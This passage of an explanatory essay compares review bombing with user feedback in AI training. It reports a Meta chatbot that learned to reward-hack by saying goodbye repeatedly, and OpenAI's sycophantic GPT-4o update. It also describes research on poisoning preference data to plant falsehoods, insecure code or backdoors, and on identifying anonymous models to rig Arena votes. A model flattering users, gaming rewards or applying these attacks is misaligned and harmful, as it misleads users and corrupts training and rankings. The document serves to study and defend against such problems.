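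Wirzburger also believes that platforms care mainly about smooth shopping, so they put protests, which disrupt it, in the same category as abuse and false information. Their rules are often vague. Google and Amazon prohibit inauthentic reviews or the manipulation of ratings, but in his view neither gives clear criteria for deleting a review or banning a user. He accepts that vague rules partly guard against people who look for loopholes, but he thinks dissent needs rules that are either clear or generous. He warns that racist and sexist campaigns make the public more willing to accept restrictions, which platforms then apply to other protests.

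The platforms' best argument is that a score exists to inform buyers. People usually look up a restaurant to learn about the food, and a game to learn whether it is fun. A protester who gives one star to pressure a company is using buyers' information to do it. Protesters also have other outlets, and on Steam they can still explain themselves in a public review.

Counting every protest would give influence to whoever can mobilize the most people, regardless of the cause. The users who attacked *Captain Marvel* were also protesting. Wirzburger considers such attacks obviously odious and wants platforms to distinguish harmful speech from useful speech. But a platform that counts a protest about working conditions and discards one about an actor's remarks is deciding which causes matter, and he says platforms can't decide that for their users.

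Platforms could avoid much of this problem by judging how raters behave rather than what they are campaigning for. They could remove threats, sock puppets and false claims of having used a product, and keep sincere ratings whatever the complaint. That would answer much of Wirzburger's criticism, but platforms would also have to count many sincere ratings he would find repugnant.

His criticism applies better to Google than to Valve. He writes that Steam doesn't explain its algorithm or its human review, and the notice on a game's page does refer only to "off-topic review activity" without naming the topic. But Valve has published its general criterion and its reasoning in a difficult case, and it lets users reject its judgement. Google deleted reviews from Robinhood's page and gave readers no setting to bring them back. Valve could publish a short reason for each exclusion window with little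 effort, and players could then check whether the company treats similar complaints alike.

### Copy protection as a test case

Valve said in its 2019 announcement that, after a long debate, its staff had decided to treat complaints about copy protection and changes to license agreements as off-topic. They reasoned that the typical player cares less about these issues, and that players who do care are usually willing to look further into a game before buying it.

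Neither reason shows that copy protection is irrelevant to whether buyers will be happy. If only a few buyers care about it, an accurate score should still be a little lower. Even under the second reason, the complaint matters to some buyers, who are left to find it themselves.

Valve's evidence that scores usually recover is stronger, but a score can recover even when the complaint was useful. People who would have hated the copy protection may read about it and not buy the game, which leaves the later reviews to people who don't mind it. Reviews can also miss problems that appear later. A buyer of *Spore* could reach the limit of three activations years after writing a positive review.

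The protest made *Spore* look much worse than it was for most buyers. If one buyer in 20 had run into the activation limit and given one star instead of four because of it, the average would have fallen by 0.15 stars. The campaign pushed it down to 1.5 stars. An exclusion window would probably have made the score more accurate, but it would also have left out ratings from people who really were locked out of a game they had paid for.

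The line is even harder to draw when copy protection (DRM) affects how a game runs, as it did in *Resident Evil Revelations*. HotHardware counts unnecessary DRM among the good reasons for a wave of negative reviews, alongside updates that break a game. Valve's current guide for developers also calls opinions about a company's business practices "valid feedback". But the guide still allows for excluding surges unrelated to the product or service, so a thousand complaints about DRM in one weekend might not count, even though a single complaint clearly does.

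A platform can inform buyers about copy protection without letting complaints about it affect the score. Steam store pages already state when a game uses third-party DRM, and when Steam excludes a period of reviews from the score, it could include a description of the complaint in a notice. Buyers who care would find out quickly, and the score would still mostly reflect the game. But this wouldn't satisfy protesters who want the publisher to change its mind, because a notice hurts the publisher less than a ruined score. Better information can't resolve that conflict, because these protesters want to use the score to hurt the publisher, which the platform is trying to prevent.

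### What the law forbids

The law offers little guidance because it deals mainly with businesses. In the United States, the FTC's 2024 rule against fake and paid reviews also bars businesses from using unfounded legal threats or intimidation to get rid of a negative review, and the Consumer Review Fairness Act of 2016 voids standard contract terms that forbid customers to post honest reviews. Neither requires a platform to count protest ratings in its score.

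Since 2022, the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive has prohibited traders from submitting false reviews, or having others submit them, to promote products. Traders also may not claim that reviews come from real customers unless they take reasonable steps to check, and they must tell consumers whether and how they check. The directive covers traders and people acting on their behalf, not private individuals who speak for themselves.

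Unpaid, sincere protest therefore falls outside both sets of rules, even when thousands of people coordinate it. Rules like these could probably cover conduct today like that of the fantasy author who rated down her competitors on Goodreads, because she was promoting her own book. Protesters can still be sued for defamation if they make false factual claims, and they can also break a platform's own rules. Steam, for example, forbids reviewing from several accounts or coercing other players into leaving reviews.

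European law does more to address Wirzburger's complaint about secrecy. Under the Digital Services Act, all but the smallest online platforms must give a user a reason when they remove the user's post or make it less visible for breaking platform rules, and must let the user contest the decision. A deletion like Google's would seem to require such an explanation if it happened in Europe today. It is less clear whether an exclusion window would, because the review stays in place and only stops counting toward the score.

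## How user feedback enters the training of AI models

Steam lets players turn off the filter that excludes some reviews from a game's score and see how the score changes, but people outside an AI company can't see how a thumbs-up affects its model. They have to infer how companies use these ratings from privacy policies, two papers by researchers at Meta, and OpenAI's accounts of an update that went wrong.

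### From the button to the model

A company that trains on thumbs-ups goes through roughly these steps:

1. It logs the rating together with the conversation.
2. It filters the conversations and takes a sample.
3. It turns the sample into labeled examples, each with an answer, the conversation before it, and the user's reaction.
4. It trains a reward model on the examples.
5. It either trains the chatbot to write answers that the reward model scores highly, or uses the scores to choose among several candidate answers.
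6. It tests the new version, usually including a trial with a small share of users, and decides whether to release it.

According to OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a thumbs-up or thumbs-down allows the company to train on the entire conversation, even if the user has opted out of training. Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* has a similar exception for users who have turned off the setting that lets Google improve its models with their chats. If they submit feedback, Google collects it along with the last 24 hours of their chats. Human reviewers read this material, and Google keeps it for up to three years.

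When a user gives a thumbs-up or thumbs-down, Anthropic stores the whole conversation for up to five years and may train on it, according to its page *Is my data used for model training?*. It also keeps feedback from its business products for up to five years. OpenAI doesn't train on business customers' data unless they opt in. Meta lists people's interactions with its AI features among its training data. The data Facebook collects from these interactions includes feedback given to the AI, according to Naidu (2025) in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads*.

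These policies mostly establish what a company is allowed to do. OpenAI has confirmed that it used thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings in training, and Meta's researchers have described their methods in detail. Google and Anthropic reserve the right to train on feedback but don't disclose in their policies how much they use it. None of the four appears to publish how much weight ratings have in its current models, or whether it checks the ratings for coordination.

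Privacy protections may make it harder to check for repeat raters. Anthropic removes the link between feedback and the user's ID before using the feedback, and Google disconnects reviewed chats from the user's account. Unless someone checks for repeat raters before that happens, the people who prepare the training data can't tell whether a hundred thumbs-downs came from a hundred users or from one.

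*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) gives the most detailed public description of filtering and sampling. It covers the models behind Meta's AI characters, which people create and chat with on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After removing private and unsafe material, the researchers discarded prompts that were too similar in meaning to others and limited each character to 3 percent of the sampled conversations. These rules were meant to ensure variety, but they would also weaken a campaign whose members all sent the same prompt or rated the same character. They would do little against dishonest ratings spread over ordinary conversations.

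### Meta's experiment with "Love" reactions

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, followed user reactions through the whole process. Users of the Meta AI chatbot could press and hold an answer to give it a heart, which Meta calls a "Love" reaction. They did this for about one message in a thousand.

The researchers chose hearts partly because people who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to return. If a user's share of hearts was 10 percentage points higher, the odds of still being active in the second week were 8 percent higher. The figure for thumbs-ups was 5 percent. This is only a correlation, and people who already liked the chatbot would probably both give more hearts and return.

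The training set had one million examples, of which 100,000 had received a heart. At the usual rate it would take about 100 million messages to collect that many hearts, so answers with hearts made up a far larger share of the training data than of the chatbot's ordinary traffic. The other 900,000 answers counted as negative examples only because nobody had given them a heart. On a product page, by contrast, people who don't rate have no effect on the score.

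The reward model read up to ten turns of a conversation and estimated the probability p that the latest answer would get a heart. Its training minimized

−log p for an answer with a heart, and −log(1 − p) for an answer without one,

which penalizes confident mistakes the most. To check the result, Han and colleagues took ten versions of the chatbot that Meta had already tested on users. They compared the average predicted score of each version, on a fixed set of 10,000 prompts, with the change in hearts that Meta had observed. The correlation was 0.95. Ten versions is a small sample, but the researchers considered the prediction good enough to help decide which versions to release. Used like that, ratings can influence which chatbot people get even if the chatbot itself never trains on them.

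Han and colleagues then trained a chatbot with three reward models at once. One predicted hearts, and the other two scored helpfulness and safety based on expert annotators' judgements. For each prompt, the chatbot wrote four answers, and the training moved it towards the one with the highest score. The researchers made three versions that differed only in the weight given to hearts, randomly assigned users to them, and collected at least a million prompts for each.

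| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in rate of hearts | n/a | +9.7% | +28% |
| Helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Answers containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28 percent gain, about 280 extra hearts per million messages, is far too large to be chance, but the 9.7 percent gain is barely significant by the usual test. That test also treats every prompt as independent, although many came from the same users, so the smaller gain is less certain than it looks.

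The gains came with a drop in helpfulness. The helpfulness score fell by 16 percent in the aggressive version, but the percentage doesn't mean much because only differences between such scores have a clear interpretation. The difference of 0.25 implies that the helpfulness model would favor a typical answer from the aggressive version over one from the baseline about 44 percent of the time, which is a noticeable but moderate loss.

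The answers changed mainly in tone, becoming more cheerful and using more exclamation marks, but they didn't get longer. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and companionship. The reward model was poor at distinguishing true answers from false ones, so training on hearts would not have made the chatbot more accurate.

The reward model also learned an unsafe preference. Users seldom give a heart to a refusal, even when the chatbot is right to refuse, so the model sometimes gave valid refusals low scores. Han and colleagues tried to filter out the examples responsible, but this helped only slightly, so they left adversarial examples in the data and relied on the separate safety reward to compensate. The safety reward seems to have contained most of the problem, since safety violations rose by a little over one percentage point in both trained versions.

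One result was reward hacking, in which a model raises its score in a way its developers didn't want. People often give a heart as they end a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get one, so the chatbot learned to say goodbye. Both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline, and the aggressive version sometimes said goodbye again and again to users who had typed gibberish. Han and colleagues saw no such loops in the moderate version, although it too said "bye" almost three times as often as the baseline. Lowering the weight on hearts limited the problem but didn't solve it.

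### Why honest ratings can mislead a model

Nie and colleagues ran into similar problems with the AI characters. They tried predicting five user reactions: hearts, thumbs-ups, thumbs-downs, written feedback, and continuing the conversation within ten minutes. Predictions of thumbs-ups and continued conversations mostly agreed with the main reward model, which they had trained on paid annotators' preferences. But the researchers considered these predictions too biased to optimize directly.

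Some of the bias in user ratings comes from their timing. Users often leave clarifying questions unrated and give a thumbs-up to the full answer that follows, so a reward model trained on their ratings learns to score long answers above clarifying questions. Users also tend to rate at the end of a conversation, when flattery and pleasantries are common, so the model learns to score those highly as well.

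Other biases come from the conversation around the answer, and these too can arise when everyone rates honestly. The ratio of positive to negative ratings differs between, for example, romantic role-play and image generation, so a reward model can predict ratings from the type of conversation instead of the quality of the answer. It can also give too much weight to how satisfied the user seemed earlier.

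A reward model trained on user traffic scored version 12 of Nie and colleagues' chatbot above version 11 in 70.7 percent of comparisons, but one trained on conversations with internal testers did so in only 43.7 percent. When Meta tried version 12 on the public, engagement among active users was 2.9 percent lower than with the previous version. The researchers concluded that version 12 had been tuned too closely to one reward model, and they now treat a win rate above 65 percent as a warning. Optimizing against any reward model carries this risk, so the result isn't specific evidence against thumbs ratings.

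They settled on using thumbs and continued conversations only to help rank candidate answers. The chatbots write several answers to a real user's prompt, and reward models score them. If the best answer passes a threshold, it becomes a training example. User feedback can therefore only affect the choice among answers the chatbots have already written, and annotators' preferences also affect that choice. Under direct optimization, by contrast, training keeps adjusting the chatbot's answers to raise their score, which can lead it to say goodbye to everyone.

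Ranking still affects training, because the next version learns from the winning answers, so a small bias could accumulate over many versions. The two Meta teams also worked on different products, and without a direct comparison it is hard to know how much safer ranking is than the low weight Han and colleagues used.

Researchers outside the companies have mostly studied a different kind of feedback, namely what users write in their next message. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, Liu, Zhang and Choi (2025) examined two public collections of conversations, one of them from Chatbot Arena. In both, the prompts that led to praise were slightly more toxic than randomly chosen ones. In the Chatbot Arena data, many were jailbreaks, or attempts to get a model to break its safety rules, and users praised the model for going along. Training on praised answers could therefore make a model less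 safe even if nobody had set out to poison the feedback. However, small differences like these are uncertain because the program used to find praise and complaints made many mistakes.

They also tried using the content of complaints to improve a model's answers. This helped on a test with short questions but not on one with longer, more complex tasks.

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, think that tests understate the value of user feedback. They had two language models revise flawed answers from real conversations, with and without the user's complaint. The larger model fixed the problem in 89 percent of cases with the complaint and 70 percent without it, and the smaller model in 53 and 26 percent. The researchers then took the cases where only the revision based on the complaint had worked and asked another language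 model which revision was better. It chose the successful revision only 34 percent of the time when the larger model had written it, and 54 percent when the smaller model had.

That would explain why useful feedback can look useless in automated tests. But these figures depend on a program's judgement of whether a revision fixed the problem, and its judgements agreed only weakly with human ones on real conversations. They agreed much better when the researchers had inserted the errors themselves, and complaints helped in those cases too.

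Even a valid complaint may not apply to anyone else. By the researchers' count, only 48 percent of the complaints in real conversations should change the answer for every user who asks the same question. Someone who asks for a pasta recipe and then says it should be vegan has a reasonable complaint, but a developer shouldn't make all pasta recipes vegan. The developer can easily tell this from the written message but not from a thumbs-down alone.

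### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI learned that ordinary ratings could badly mislead it when it updated GPT-4o, a model that some users later campaigned to keep. The rollout began on 24 April 2025 and finished the next day. At the time, about 500 million people used ChatGPT every week. The new version was sycophantic, or too eager to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions.

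By Sunday, OpenAI had decided the model wasn't behaving as intended. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation, to limit the damage. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

In *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published shortly afterwards, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It gave a fuller explanation on 2 May in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). The update had combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of what ChatGPT remembered about users, and an additional reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI believed that together they had weakened its main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy, and that the ratings had probably made the shift worse because users sometimes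 prefer agreeable answers.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. Its automated evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had not specifically asked them to look for sycophancy, and none of the evaluations required for release measured it. OpenAI chose to rely on the users' positive reactions over the testers' impressions.

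That trial was very unlikely to catch the problem, because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-ups and thumbs-downs, the same kind of signal it had just added to the training. If a model has learned to get thumbs-ups by flattering people, a test that counts thumbs-ups will score the flattery as an improvement. Han and colleagues partly avoided this problem by also measuring helpfulness and safety with separate reward models.

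OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy before each release and to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch even when its quantitative results are good. It also planned an additional trial phase with volunteers, who are self-selected, just like people who write reviews.

The ratings behind this update came from users who, without coordinating, pressed a button under answers they liked, as OpenAI had invited them to. The episode suggests that ordinary feedback can noticeably change a model used by hundreds of millions of people, and that a company can miss the change even with several layers of testing. But OpenAI never isolated how much these ratings contributed. Meta's experiment is better evidence that user reactions can cause such changes, because its three versions differed only in the weight given to heart reactions.

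Neither case shows that a small group could do the same. A preference for agreeable answers or friendly goodbyes is common enough to show up across the ratings of a huge number of users. A campaign would have to make its preference visible among those ratings, many of which might conflict with it.

### Hidden and delayed effects

The *Helldivers 2* reviews put pressure on Sony partly because anyone could count them. Only a chatbot company's employees can see how many thumbs-downs its chatbot gets, so people who agree to give thumbs-downs can't embarrass the company with the total.

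The effect is also harder to predict than a change in an average. Meta's users could not have calculated that giving hearts to friendly farewells would lead a chatbot to say goodbye to people typing gibberish. A reward model also scores answers that nobody has rated, so even its developers may notice the result only after they have trained a chatbot with it.

Feedback also can't affect a model until the company releases a new version. Meta released eight versions of its character models between August 2024 and April 2025, roughly one a month, and GPT-4o received five major updates in about a year. Sony gave in to the *Helldivers 2* players after four days, much sooner than a typical model update would have arrived. A company might also store ratings and train on them well after a dispute has ended.

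Mistakes are also harder to undo in a trained model than in an average rating. Metacritic can delete a set of ratings and recalculate the average, leaving every other rating in place. OpenAI could restore an earlier version of GPT-4o, but only by giving up everything else in the April update.

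## What experiments show about deliberately poisoned feedback

Feedback poisoning means giving ratings in order to change a model. The users whose thumbs-ups probably made GPT-4o more sycophantic weren't trying to do that. Researchers had shown earlier that corrupted preference data can change a model, but the attackers in their experiments could usually do more than a chatbot user can. *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?* (2025) describes RankPoison, an attack in which a malicious annotator switches the labels on pairs of answers. In other experiments, the attacker wrote both the question and the answer. Chatbot users can't write the answers they rate, so it wasn't obvious that these results applied to thumbs-ups.

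### An attacker with only prompts and votes

*LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) limited the attacker to what any user can do. The attacker chooses what to ask and which answers to approve, but the model writes the answers, and the attacker has no access to the rest of the training data.

An attacker who rates a model's answers can approve a falsehood only if the model states it. Because language models choose their words partly at random, the attacker can word a request so that the model sometimes gives a true answer and sometimes a false one, and then approve only the false ones. If the company trains on those ratings, the false answer should become more likely. The attacker hopes that people who ask about the subject in the ordinary way will then get it more often too.

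Hillel and colleagues mainly used a form of preference tuning called KTO, which works with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down on a single answer. For every approved answer, the training tries to make this quantity small:

1 − σ(β(r − z)), where r = log(probability of the answer now / probability before training).

The function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and larger numbers give larger results. β is a fixed setting, and z measures how far the model has moved from its starting point overall. The quantity shrinks as r grows, so training makes approved answers more likely than they were at the start. For a disapproved answer, the expression inside σ changes sign, so training makes that answer less likely. The attacker wants roughly even odds because an answer the model already gives every time can't become more likely.

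The main experiments used Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with 7 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). The researchers checked the results on a second model of similar size. The standard training set had 2,000 examples, of which 200 were poisoned and the rest came from a public collection of preference data.

The researchers simulated the user's part in the attack. They built the poisoned examples from prepared requests, answers and ratings, and separately tested whether models would produce the false answers when asked. GPT-5 did so 43 percent of the time and the two small models 47 and 68 percent, so the first step of the attack seems feasible.

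### Choosing a false answer

The table shows the results with 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000. DPO (direct preference optimization) is a second training method that learns from pairs of better and worse answers.

| False or harmful content | Method | Multiple choice | Free text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about an invented animal | KTO | 51% or 65% (5% before) | about as before |
| Invented financial news | KTO | 81% (34% before) | about as before |
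| Insecure code | KTO | 53% | 60% |
| Facts about an invented animal | DPO | 11% | 5% |

For the invented animal, the result was 51 percent with the simpler requests and 65 percent when they also included the question the attacker wanted to influence. The model's score on a short test of general knowledge and reasoning hardly changed, so a company relying on such a test would have missed the attack.

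The multiple-choice questions about the animal had two options, so guessing would produce the false answer half the time. At 51 percent, the model no longer identified the animal as invented, but it picked the false claim about as often as guessing would. At 65 percent, it picked the false claim moderately more often than that. The increase from 5 percent is large, but saying that the model learned a false fact would overstate it.

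The result for false news held up when the researchers added clean data. With 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 clean ones, the model still chose the false headline 73 percent of the time, a drop of 8 percentage points after the poisoned share fell from 10 percent to about 1 percent. Hillel and colleagues suspect that the poisoned examples all push the model in one direction, while most ordinary feedback is about something else and doesn't counteract them.

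If that's right, the attack should be harder on a subject many users ask about. One of the false headlines claimed that the S&P 500 stock index had fallen 9 percent in a day. The clean data in the experiment probably contained very little on that subject. A real chatbot often gets questions about the stock market, and some honest users would give a thumbs-down to an answer that reported an imaginary crash.

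### Stating it unprompted

People seldom ask a chatbot to choose between two statements. When the researchers asked open questions about the invented animals or the news, the models mostly answered as they had before the attack, even when 2,000 of 5,000 examples were poisoned. In a preliminary experiment with 5,000 of 10,000 examples poisoned, the false content appeared in 16 percent of answers. A company's users are very unlikely to devote half their feedback to one false claim.

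When the researchers wrote the training examples themselves, pairing ordinary questions with false answers, 200 examples were enough for the model to state the falsehood in 93 percent of its free-text answers. Preference tuning can therefore teach a model a false fact. The attack seems to have fallen short because a user can approve a false answer only when the model gives one, which happens mostly in response to contrived requests, and what the model learns from those requests mostly fails to carry over to ordinary questions.

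Question format may not explain the whole gap between the multiple-choice and free-text results. The researchers trained more cautiously for the free-text tests, with a learning rate one fifth as high and three passes through the data, because the model could otherwise break down.

Insecure code was the exception. The attacker approved programs that connect to a website without checking that the site is genuine, and 60 percent of the trained model's answers to open-ended coding requests then had this flaw. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it's easier to make a model more likely to do something it can already do than to teach it a new claim that contradicts what it has learned. The unplanned changes in the previous section fit that explanation, since Meta's chatbot could already say goodbye and GPT-4o could already flatter. Attackers would probably have the most success reinforcing bad habits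 that a model already has.

The results with DPO are much weaker, at 11 percent compared with 51 or 65 percent for KTO, although Hillel and colleagues call them comparable. In free text, DPO reached 5 percent, slightly more than KTO with the same number of examples, but both figures are low. An attacker usually doesn't know which method a company uses.

The researchers didn't try to poison a commercial system, and they acknowledge that companies may have safeguards the study couldn't evaluate. For example, Meta's filter for similar prompts would probably remove many of the poisoned examples. Nobody appears to have independently repeated the experiment. More recent studies test related attacks, mostly ones in which the attacker can write or relabel training data.

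### Number versus share

A review bomb's effect on an average rating depends on the ratio of attackers to honest raters. But if the false-news result is typical, an attacker poisoning a model's feedback needs roughly the same number of examples however much honest data there is.

Souly, Rando and colleagues found this pattern in pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, 2025). They trained 72 models with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters and mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the text. The documents were meant to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when a prompt contains a certain trigger. Here, the trigger made the model write gibberish.

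With 250 poisoned documents, the backdoor worked at every model size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The poison made up 0.00016 percent of the largest models' training text. With 100 poisoned documents, the backdoor didn't work. Souly and colleagues then tested supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns from examples of good answers. Increasing the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 also made little difference.

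Neither stage uses votes, and the attacker in this study could write the poisoned text. Anthropic, whose researchers took part, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviour. Clean text rarely contains the trigger, so almost nothing in it contradicts the backdoor. The result may be weak evidence about attacks on behaviour that the clean data covers thoroughly.

Adding clean data can even strengthen an attack. Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Homeopathic Learning*, instructed a model to answer only in German and had it produce 5,000 lists of numbers for a user named Michael. The lists contained no German words, and a copy of the model fine-tuned on them never answered in German. The researchers then added 100,000 ordinary lists made for other users. With these included, the copy answered in German to 72 percent of the prompts that mentioned Michael and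 to none of the others.

They attribute this to the clean lists, which show the model what is special about the poisoned ones. When every example mentions Michael, his name doesn't distinguish one example from another, so the model doesn't learn to connect it with anything. The effect requires a trigger and a minimum number of poisoned examples, and it was strongest when the clean examples closely resembled the poisoned ones. The experiment used fine-tuning with no users voting, but it suggests that a company could test a suspicious batch of feedback by training on it alone, find nothing wrong, and still plant a backdoor by mixing the batch with the rest of its data.

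Some theoretical work points the other way. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (Nika, Nöther and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many comparisons an attacker must add to an existing dataset to make a model adopt a chosen policy, meaning a complete pattern of behaviour. According to the summary in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026), that number grows in proportion to the size of the original dataset. An attacker facing ten times as many honest comparisons would need ten times as many poisoned ones, just as shifting an average by a given amount takes ten times as many added ratings when there are ten times as many to begin with.

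Yang and colleagues studied attackers who switch the labels on existing comparisons, and their result helps explain how both findings can be right. To reach a target exactly, the attacker must switch at least

G/(2β)

labels. G is the strength with which the honest data would pull a model away from the attacker's target, and 2β is the most that one switched label can offset. If the honest comparisons contradict the target, each of them adds to G, so the number of labels the attacker needs grows with the dataset. If hardly any of them concern the attacker's subject, G can stay small however many there are. The same reasoning applies to comparisons that an attacker adds, because the pull of a single comparison is limited. The proof covers only a simplified type of model, so nobody can use it to calculate how many votes it would take to change ChatGPT.

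*Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) gives the example of a rater who disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates a preference about a feature of the answers that the others don't care about. In the worst case, this one rater can make the result arbitrarily bad.

A campaign to make a chatbot less friendly to everyone would probably have to outweigh many honest ratings, since friendliness matters in most conversations. A campaign to make it repeat a falsehood about a small restaurant might need only a fixed and fairly small number of ratings, because almost nobody else asks about that restaurant. If so, small businesses would be easy targets, as they are on review sites. No experiment has compared popular and obscure subjects using real feedback.

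### Attacks on more than one stage of training

Companies train a chatbot in several stages, and a later stage can undo an earlier attack. In *Sequential Data Poisoning in LLM Post-Training*, Sanderson, Wang and colleagues (2026) planted a backdoor during supervised fine-tuning that made models comply with harmful requests. Preference tuning on clean data then reduced the backdoor's success rate to nearly zero. When they poisoned only the comparisons used to train a reward model, even switching 5 percent of the labels had no meaningful effect on the chatbot.

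When Sanderson and colleagues poisoned both stages with the same trigger, the backdoor worked. With DPO, the effects of the two attacks added up, and an attacker did better by splitting a fixed number of poisoned examples between the stages than by using them all in one. They call this the single-attacker illusion, because a company that tests each stage separately would conclude that each was safe.

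The failed attack on the reward model is encouraging for companies that train with reward models, as Meta does. Hillel and colleagues trained the chatbot directly on the ratings, a method that may be easier to attack. But the two studies tried to plant different things, so this comparison is only suggestive.

Clean preference tuning also doesn't always remove a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), one type of pretraining poison still succeeded 16 percent of the time on average after DPO in a 4-billion-parameter model. The three runs ranged from 3 to 27 percent, so the outcome depended heavily on chance.

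Preference tuning may be more vulnerable to poisoning than supervised fine-tuning. *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation* (2026) develops mathematical guarantees, called certificates, about how many training examples an attacker would have to change to alter a model's output. By this measure, supervised fine-tuning was substantially more secure than DPO, a preference-tuning method.

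### Removing the most influential comparisons

One proposed defence resembles the trimmed mean. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks*, first estimate K, the largest number of labels an attacker could have switched. They then calculate how much each comparison would affect training if someone had switched its label, and remove the K comparisons with the largest effect. A gentler version keeps every comparison but gives the influential ones less weight.

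The method is attractive against a crowd of real users whose accounts look normal, because the developer doesn't have to identify the attackers. But it also discards honest comparisons, even when nobody has attacked. It works best against attackers who concentrate on the most influential comparisons. Yang and colleagues tested it on three real preference datasets, but mostly with very simple models. They also considered only switched labels, whereas a user who poisons feedback adds new conversations, so it's unclear how well the method would handle the attack in *LLM Hypnosis*.

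### What a crowd adds to a lone attacker

When the attack in *LLM Hypnosis* worked, it took 100 or 200 ratings, so in principle one patient person could poison feedback alone. But the researchers put every poisoned rating into the training set, whereas a company that collects millions of ratings will probably train on only some of them.

If a company used one in 50 rated conversations for training, getting 100 poisoned examples into the training set would take about 5,000 ratings. One person giving 20 a day would need eight months, while 500 people giving ten each could do it in an afternoon. A crowd would also phrase its requests in more varied ways and use hundreds of genuine accounts, so a filter for similar prompts or a limit on each account's ratings would block fewer of its ratings.

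However, adding participants may bring diminishing returns. Tests in PoisonBench, a benchmark for preference poisoning, showed a log-linear relationship between the share of poisoned data and its effect, according to *Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*. If that means the effect grows with the logarithm of the share, going from 100 participants to 200 helps a campaign about as much as going from 1,000 to 2,000.

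A crowd trying to change a chatbot also has to agree on more than a rating. One-star reviews all lower a game's average, whatever the reviewers' reasons, but thumbs-downs on many unrelated chatbot answers make each of those answers less likely and may give the model no common pattern to learn. None of these experiments tested a mass of angry thumbs-downs, the closest equivalent to a review bomb.

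Research on algorithmic collective action studies groups whose members agree on something specific. In *Algorithmic Collective Action with Two Collectives* (2025), members of one group plant the same signal in their resumes and change the resumes' labels so that a model trained on this data puts any resume with the signal into the category they want. A second group plants its own signal in the same data. This resembles a rating campaign more than a lone attacker's backdoor does, but the members of these groups can edit both the text and the label, while chatbot users control only what they ask and how they rate.

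To get hundreds of people to approve one particular falsehood, somebody also has to post instructions where the participants will see them. The company can read those instructions too, and it may have weeks to find and discard the poisoned ratings before it next trains a model. A lone attacker who tells nobody doesn't give the company that warning.

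## Vote rigging on public AI leaderboards

Votes on a public leaderboard change a ranking that anyone can look up, whereas a thumbs-up inside a chatbot has no visible effect. The best-known leaderboard opened in May 2023 as Chatbot Arena, later became LMArena, and has been called Arena since January 2026. More than 5 million people use it each month, according to Arena.

### How Arena turns votes into a ranking

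Visitors to Arena vote for one of two anonymous answers or call a tie, and the site then reveals which models wrote them. Only votes cast before the reveal count towards the ranking, according to Arena's *FAQ*. Visitors can also compare two models they pick by name, but those votes don't count. Under the rules in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*, most public models have about the same chance of appearing, and a new model needs at least 1,000 votes before Arena lists it.

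Arena calculates the ratings with the Bradley-Terry model, a standard statistical model for paired comparisons. On the scale familiar from chess ratings, it gives the probability that model A beats model B as

P(A beats B) = 1/(1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400)),

where R_A and R_B are the two ratings. Equal ratings mean a 50 percent chance, and a lead of 100 points means 64 percent. Arena looks for the set of ratings that makes all the recorded votes, taken together, as likely as possible.

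With only two models, the gap follows directly from the votes:

R_A − R_B = 400 × log₁₀(A's wins/B's wins).

The number of votes an attacker needs grows in proportion to the number already cast, as it does with an average star rating. If model A has won 550 of 1,000 votes against model B, it leads by 35 points, and 100 extra votes for B erase the lead. If A has won 5,500 of 10,000, 100 extra votes for B only reduce the lead to 31 points, and erasing it takes 1,000.

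Attackers can choose what to rate on a product page, but on Arena they have to wait until the model they are targeting appears, then recognize it without seeing its name.

### Recognizing a model by its answers

Huang, Nasr and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards*, showed that the second problem is easy to solve. They told the site's operators about it in August 2024, and three of the operators became co-authors.

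The simplest way to identify an anonymous model is to ask for its name. This worked more than 90 percent of the time for some models and never for others, such as Gemini 1.5 Flash. It is also of little use on Arena, which discards votes when an answer reveals the model's name.

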